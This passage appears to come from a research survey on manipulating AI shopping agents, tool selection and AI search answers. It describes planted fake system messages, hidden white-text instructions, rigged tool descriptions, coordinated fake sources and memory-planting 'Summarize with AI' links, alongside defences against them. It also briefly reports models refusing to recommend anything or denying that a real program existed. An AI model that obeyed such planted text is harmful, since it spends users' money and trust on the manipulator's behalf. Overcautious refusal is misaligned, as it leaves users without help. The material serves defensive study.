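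| Tactic | What the description contained | Gives the agent an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | False Michelin and hygiene credentials | No |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and 50,000 satisfied customers | No |
| Loss aversion | Warnings of contamination at nearby restaurants | Not directly |
| Basic injection | A fake system message to always choose this business | Yes |
| Strong injection | A fake emergency alert not to contact named rivals | Yes |

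Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strong injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Injections often led these three models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. False credentials and invented popularity also increased the payments it received, especially from the open models.

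Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model most resistant to manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions, so a business could win a sale from it by replying faster, even without persuasive text. By contrast, the stronger models showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results.

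The manipulation results don't measure how well models resist skilled persuasion, because Bansal and colleagues wrote each tactic in advance and no business refined its wording against the buying agents. Some tactics were crude, using capital letters and claims that a model could easily distrust.

### Why injection defences miss persuasion

Most defences against prompt injection look for commands. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) notes that every attack in the standard benchmarks issues a command, and that defences train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text or search the model's internal activity for signs of them. It cites work by Luo and Chen in which a single polluted web page shifted up to 27% of consumer recommendations to a product that didn't exist. Even guidance about shopping tends to assume commands. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025)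 analyses a program that summarises product reviews, and the threat it considers from reviewers is a planted instruction to promote or discredit a product.

The defences in earlier sections don't work against the sentence about 10,000 customers. It contains no instruction for a filter to flag. Marking the page as data makes no difference, because the model already uses the sentence as data. Training a model to act as if planted instructions were absent doesn't help, because the description is ordinary content that the task requires. MELON detects tool calls that planted text causes on its own, and this sentence causes none.

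Isolation fails because the user has authorised a purchase and left the choice of product open. If CaMeL's reader model picks the seller's headphones and they cost under £150, the policy allows the payment. A stricter policy could refuse any purchase that a product page influenced, but then the agent couldn't shop.

A log of one purchase also contains too little evidence to detect the effect, which appears only when someone compares many runs with and without the wording. If the wording raises an agent's chance of picking a kettle from 10% to 15%, each choice is still reasonable.

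A detector can look for persuasion instead of commands. *SCI-Defense* (2026) has a language model score text on five dimensions, including appeals to authority and to popularity. A single certificate or a plain review count scores low, while many endorsements together or an urgent warning about stock score high. This should catch the cruder tactics in Magentic Marketplace. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" would probably score low because it is a plain statement of fact, and it had the largest price-equivalent for GPT-4o of any sentence in the table. A seller who tests wordings can also discard those that the detector flags.

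### Where marketing ends and manipulation begins

Buecheler and colleagues treat every sentence in their experiments as true of the product, and they consider it legitimate for a seller to choose the most effective true sentence. There is a good case for this view. Sellers have always chosen persuasive wording, and a sentence about popularity or an expert's recommendation can be useful evidence of quality. GPT-4o gave expert recommendations weight only when they were relevant. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine. Regulators can also check more easily whether a statement is false than whether it is unfairly persuasive.

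Others regard some truthful text as manipulation. The rubric in *SCI-Defense* is based on whether text informs or pressures the reader, and *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* uses the word "attacks" in its subtitle. Buecheler and colleagues' own results also support this view. Saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product gives the same information as saying that 1 out of 10 returns it, but GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the product with the first description. The user would get nothing they wanted for the extra money, even though the seller didn't lie.

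The two sides agree about invented reviews and false credentials, but an agent often can't tell them from real ones. Buecheler and colleagues stress that a claim can be plausible without being verified. If anyone can freely make a claim, honest sellers gain nothing by making it. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how agents choose tools, similarly notes that registries can become uninformative when nobody can verify the descriptions in them.

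Truthfulness is probably the better rule for judging sellers, since a seller can follow it without knowing how each model will react, but it is a poor standard for judging agents. A user who asked for the best headphones under £150 is badly served if the agent's choice depended on how a product page was worded, whether or not the seller meant to exploit that. Developers can measure this dependence and treat it as a defect without deciding whether the seller did anything wrong.

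### Remedies and how well they work

Telling an agent to disregard a bias doesn't work well. When Allouah and colleagues added an instruction to ignore position, products at the top of the page kept their advantage. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before choosing isn't reliable either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this on four small open models, and the estimated position bias grew in three and reversed direction in the fourth.

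Giving the agent explicit criteria works better. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and prioritise price, the models became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the Overall Pick label, though some position bias remained. A user's criteria also need to be specific, because models differ in how they handle whatever the user leaves unspecified. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among Amazon sellers of the same product and found that they differed considerably in the weight they gave to factors such as price, ratings and delivery speed.

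If a model still makes the choice, putting products in a structured format does not stop position, labels and claims from influencing it. Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests with a plain list of data fields instead of a web page, and the effects of position and labels persisted. Buecheler and colleagues found that giving Jev the products as structured data raised the price-equivalent of the claim about 10,000 customers from 2.0% to 10.8%.

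A conventional program that compares the fields would avoid this problem. If the user wants the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres, has a rating of at least 4.3 and arrives by Friday, the program can sort the list without reading any descriptions, so their wording can't change the result. Sellers would then compete on the fields, and some would fake them. A rating 0.1 higher already had a large effect on the models' choices in the simulated shop, so sellers have good reason to buy reviews. According to *Voluntary Servitude*, detectors of fake reviews examine the accounts behind them, for example by flagging groups of accounts that review the same products within a short time. This avoids judging the text but requires data that the platform holds and the agent usually doesn't.

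Randomising the order prevents sellers and platforms from buying a good position. The agent can choose several times, with the products shuffled each time, and buy the one it picks most often. Position then favours each product equally, which is how Buecheler and colleagues kept it from distorting their averages. Shuffling doesn't reduce the effect of wording, because the wording moves with the product. It also doesn't remove the advantage of replying quickly unless the agent collects all offers up to a deadline before comparing them. Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but the search experiment suggests that it could help, because most models showed no detectable order effect when they received all the evidence at once.

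Some tricks are easier to stop because the user's intention is clear. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents in shops that add items to the cart or change the price before checkout. Under one version of the agent's instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell for added items 27% of the time and for changed prices 90% of the time. A program could catch both by comparing the final order with the product and price that the agent chose.

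A person may have to decide when a choice depends on taste. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) proposes that a second model read only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, then judge whether the evidence is good enough to justify buying. If it isn't, the software makes the agent ask for confirmation. This protects against an agent that buys too readily in order to finish the task, but the second model also reads text that the seller wrote.

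An operator could also run the kind of test that sellers use. Before a purchase, the agent would choose once from the original pages and again from versions that a program has cut down to the specifications and price. If the choices differ, the wording may be the reason, and the agent can show the user both products. Because a model's choices vary by chance, the agent would need to run each version several times to be reasonably sure, so the method makes more sense for expensive purchases.

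## Tool descriptions and web pages written for AI selection

Software providers and website owners also compete to be chosen by a model, as sellers do when they write product pages for shopping agents. An agent reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to call, and an assistant that searches the web reads pages to decide what to recommend. In both cases, the competitors write the text that the model uses to judge them.

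### Tools that compete on their descriptions

A tool's provider writes the tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, and the model chooses from this text without seeing the code. The choice determines which provider gets the traffic, and it also affects security. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that once an agent has selected a skill, an add-on that gives it a new ability, the skill's software runs with little further checking of why the agent selected it.

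In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tool's description alone can change which tool a model chooses. They took questions from a public benchmark, gave the model two copies of the tool that solves each one, edited the description of one copy, and counted how often the model used each copy correctly.

The order of the tools mattered even when their descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never used the second. The researchers therefore ran every test in both orders. *BiasBusters* (2025) notes that shuffling tools, like shuffling products, reduces the effect of position but not a model's preference for particular tools.

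The table shows how many times as often each model used the edited copy as the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective function for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Asks the model to call it whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both of the above | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.4 | 1.0 |
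| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds an example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Six edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The most effective single sentence for getting a model to select a tool combines a claim with an instruction. A filter can't just remove such instructions, because a tool's description is supposed to tell the model when to use it.

The ten models tested responded to different edits. OpenAI's o4-mini used the copy with the claim and the instruction 87.2% of the time and never used the original. "Trusted by OpenAI" also worked far better on o4-mini than on GPT-4.1. But the combination of six edits that was so effective on GPT-4.1 barely helped on o4-mini, which used the edited copy 45.4% of the time and the original 37.8%. A provider therefore has to test its wording on each model.

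The users in these tests lost almost nothing because the two copies did the same job, but real tools differ. If one tool fails 5% of the time and a rival fails 20%, an agent that picks them equally often fails 12.5% of the time. If the worse tool's description makes the agent prefer it by 7.5 to 1, the agent fails 18.2% of the time. The worse tool may also be malicious. *Advertising to Agents* describes work by Mo and colleagues in which attractive but valid descriptions made models prefer malicious tools, even when the prompt contained a defence.

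Faghih and colleagues expect only limited gains from making models less sensitive to wording, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of each tool's past behavior, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a consensus protocol. Such records would be better evidence than a description, but a provider could run its own agents to produce favorable ones. The third party would therefore need to know who controls the agent that produced each record.

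### Rewriting pages for AI answers

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means changing a web page so that an AI assistant features the page more prominently in its answers. Search engine optimisation (SEO) similarly aims to raise a page in a list of search results.

In one study, researchers tested an assistant that fetched Google's top five results for a question and used GPT-3.5 to write an answer citing them. For each question, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. They measured the page's visibility as its share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to words near the start.

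An unchanged page had a visibility of 19.3 out of 100, close to the 20 expected if five sources shared visibility equally. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2, statistics to 25.2 and references to 24.6. Repeating the user's keywords, an old search-engine optimization trick, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial assistant, quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1.

Quotations and statistics can make a page more useful, but the visibility measure doesn't depend on whether they are accurate. In one example, the rewriting model added "a staggering 70% increase" to an article about robots at work, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%.

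Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked commercial products. They built 50 web pages for fictitious cameras, books and news sites, and on some of them hid tiny white text telling the assistant to mention only the product on that page. When Microsoft's Bing Copilot chose between the fictitious cameras and models from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the hidden text raised the recommendation rate for the fictitious cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%. The researchers asked Bing to search their site, so the attack didn't have to get the pages into the search results first.

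Text planted on one page could also promote or suppress another page. Up to 25% of such attempts worked on Bing, and in 80% of the successes the answer didn't mention the page with the planted text.

### How much honest rewriting helps

Later tests found much smaller effects from rewriting that contains no hidden instructions. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) applied Aggarwal and colleagues' methods and some new ones to more than 1,900 questions about shopping, games, books, news and other subjects. The researchers measured whether the assistant cited the page earlier, reasoning that a source can take up more words in an answer without the model preferring it. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every method moved retail products down on average.

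A page's position in the list that the model read mattered far more than rewriting the page. For retail products, the best rewriting method moved a product up by 0.36 places on average, while putting it first in the list moved it up by 2.77. Ordinary SEO determines that position, so it remains the stronger tool.

These averages understate what a persistent seller can gain. The best method, which puts a summary for the model at the top of the page, moved retail products up in 26.2% of cases, moved them down in 12.8%, and did not move them in the rest. As with product descriptions, a seller who tests each change can keep only those that help. Puerto and colleagues also left out deceptive methods.

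### When every seller optimises

Nestaas and colleagues had assistants choose among four products and varied how many of the products' pages contained planted text. A seller got more recommendations by planting text than by not planting it, however many rivals were already doing so. But when all the sellers planted text, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product after reading several pages with planted text, which also left users worse off.

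Sellers who can manipulate an AI assistant can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests and recommends each of two honest sellers 40 times and neither seller 20 times. If one seller plants a manipulative line, it gets 70 recommendations and its rival gets 10. If both do, the assistant treats both as unreliable and recommends each 20 times. Each seller therefore gets more recommendations by manipulating, whatever its rival does, but when both manipulate, each gets half as many as when both were honest.

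Honest rewriting has a milder version of the problem. In Puerto and colleagues' tests, the gain per seller shrank as more sellers used the same method and approached zero when all of them did. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) found that when 80% of competitors optimised, pages using a single method were less visible than pages had been when nobody optimised.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, explains that the sources in an answer share a fixed amount of attention, so one page's gain is at least partly another's loss. Changing only one page in a test therefore can't show what happens when many pages use the same method. The survey recommends testing with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pages optimised. It also cautions that Nestaas and colleagues showed how pages interfere with one another, but not what stable state the web as a whole will reach.

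Optimising pages for AI selection doesn't have to make answers worse. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports a rewriting method that made pages more visible without reducing answer quality. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulated a repeated contest between a platform and the people who write for it. When the platform rewarded facts that sources supported and penalised suspicious text, writers made more substantial improvements and the answers were better than with conventional defences. If a platform can distinguish substantive improvements from superficial ones, competition to be selected can produce better pages. This distinction is harder to make when a seller also writes the sources that support its claims.

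### One author behind several sources

Checking several sources against one another removes most accidental errors, because sources rarely make the same mistake by accident. Agreement is much weaker evidence when one author wrote several of the sources, as in a vote over poisoned documents.

Suppose an assistant gives a little-known brand a 10% chance of being good, and an independent reviewer is three times as likely to praise a good brand as a poor one. Three pages of praise, each from a different independent reviewer, multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, from 1:9 to 3:1, a 75% chance. If one reviewer wrote all three pages, they count once, and the chance is 25%. If the brand paid for all three, the praise would appear whether or not its products were good, so the chance stays at 10%.

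*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced the top search results with fabricated pages that promoted a particular product or service. The table shows how often the models recommended it.

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
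|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading summary in the search results | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently unrelated pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking page and two that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The models hardly ever followed the hidden instructions but often accepted the false evidence. The share of all cases in which a model recommended the planted product ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

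Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three, as long as the sources looked different. Repeating the same source had almost no effect, and neither did the planted pages' rank among the results. The model treated each different-looking source as independent evidence. Similarly, reworded passages were more persuasive than identical ones in Lee and Kim's tests.

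Chen and colleagues also gave three models a prompt that told them to scrutinise sources and check them against one another. The attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Such advice helps, but an attacker can prepare for cross-checking by writing several sources that support one another.

A model can also resist fabricated sources because it trusts sources too little. In another test, three planted pages recommended a nonexistent agent skill for jobs such as payroll and trading. GPT-5.5 recommended installing it in 16 of 18 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But in a related test with genuine search results, the Claude model gave no useful answer to any of ten questions about skills for OpenClaw, a real agent program, and in eight it denied that the program or a skill for it existed.

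These experiments assume that the attacker's pages reach the top of the search results. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a commercial operation gets its pages read. They paid a Chinese GEO vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, found the accounts that posted them, and searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. This led them to 3,755 accounts on three content platforms, and they identified about 466,000 promotional articles from the 1,985 accounts they analysed. On Bilibili, the main platform, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and assistants to find them.

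The researchers then put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Known accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. The share rises to 7.2% if apparent copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the client is included, though the last figure includes genuine coverage.

In one campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles about a bicycle brand, many of which described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. Baidu's Wenxin assistant repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. A reader who counted references would have found many that seemed to agree, and a program that checked whether the references supported the answer would have found that they did.

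The campaigns didn't always work. In a wider set of questions, assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and leading brands in 68%, and clients that published more were no more likely to be named. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When asked about a client with a regulatory penalty, assistants mentioned the penalty in 19 of 25 answers. Answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% of the time otherwise. The study can't show how much of this difference the articles caused, because some clients also had genuine coverage.

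Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as a single piece of evidence, merge near-identical titles, and consider an account's history as well as the site that hosts it. Comparing articles reveals signs of coordination that a single article doesn't show. For example, about half of the Bilibili articles that reappeared under the same title on another platform, Baijiahao, did so within an hour.

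The wording of the articles is a poorer signal because the network changes it. In March 2026, a Chinese television programme exposed a GEO service that used ranked lists to promote a fictitious product. The share of the network's main Bilibili articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that posed buyers' questions became more common. The study can't show whether the programme caused this. The network could also hide its coordination, but using more accounts or posting more slowly would cost money.

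Grouping sources may not be enough when a question has no single right answer. Nestaas and colleagues expect voting over separate documents, as in RobustRAG, to work for simple facts but doubt it suits choosing among competing products. Suppose ten honest reviewers each name a favourite phone and their votes split evenly among five brands. An attacker who plants three pages for a sixth brand wins, because each of the other brands has only two votes. If all ten reviewers had agreed on a fact, the attacker would have needed more than ten pages to outvote them.

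### Links that plant recommendations

In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies that try to influence AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The buttons open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant has a memory that lasts between conversations, it may save this request and favour the company in later answers.

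Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to store entire marketing texts in the assistant's memory. Website owners can add such buttons with free software, which its makers promote as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

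This case falls between marketing and prompt injection. A company may reasonably want people to remember it as a good source, and a user could knowingly ask an assistant to remember it that way. But here the user wanted a summary, and the company wrote the rest of the request. The company's text is an instruction, unlike a sentence about satisfied customers, and it changes the assistant's behaviour after the user has left the page.

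The instruction also arrives in the user's own message, which designs such as CaMeL treat as trusted. A saved entry could undermine cross-checking, because the assistant may give one company's pages extra weight each time it compares sources. Microsoft warns that the assistant may also trust comments that strangers post on the company's site.

Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

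Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search would catch the prompts Microsoft found, but companies can avoid it by rewording their prompts. It would be more reliable for the assistant's software to save nothing from a prompt that arrived through a link until the user sees and approves the proposed entry. Users can already view and delete saved memories in most major assistants, but they have to suspect a problem before they look.
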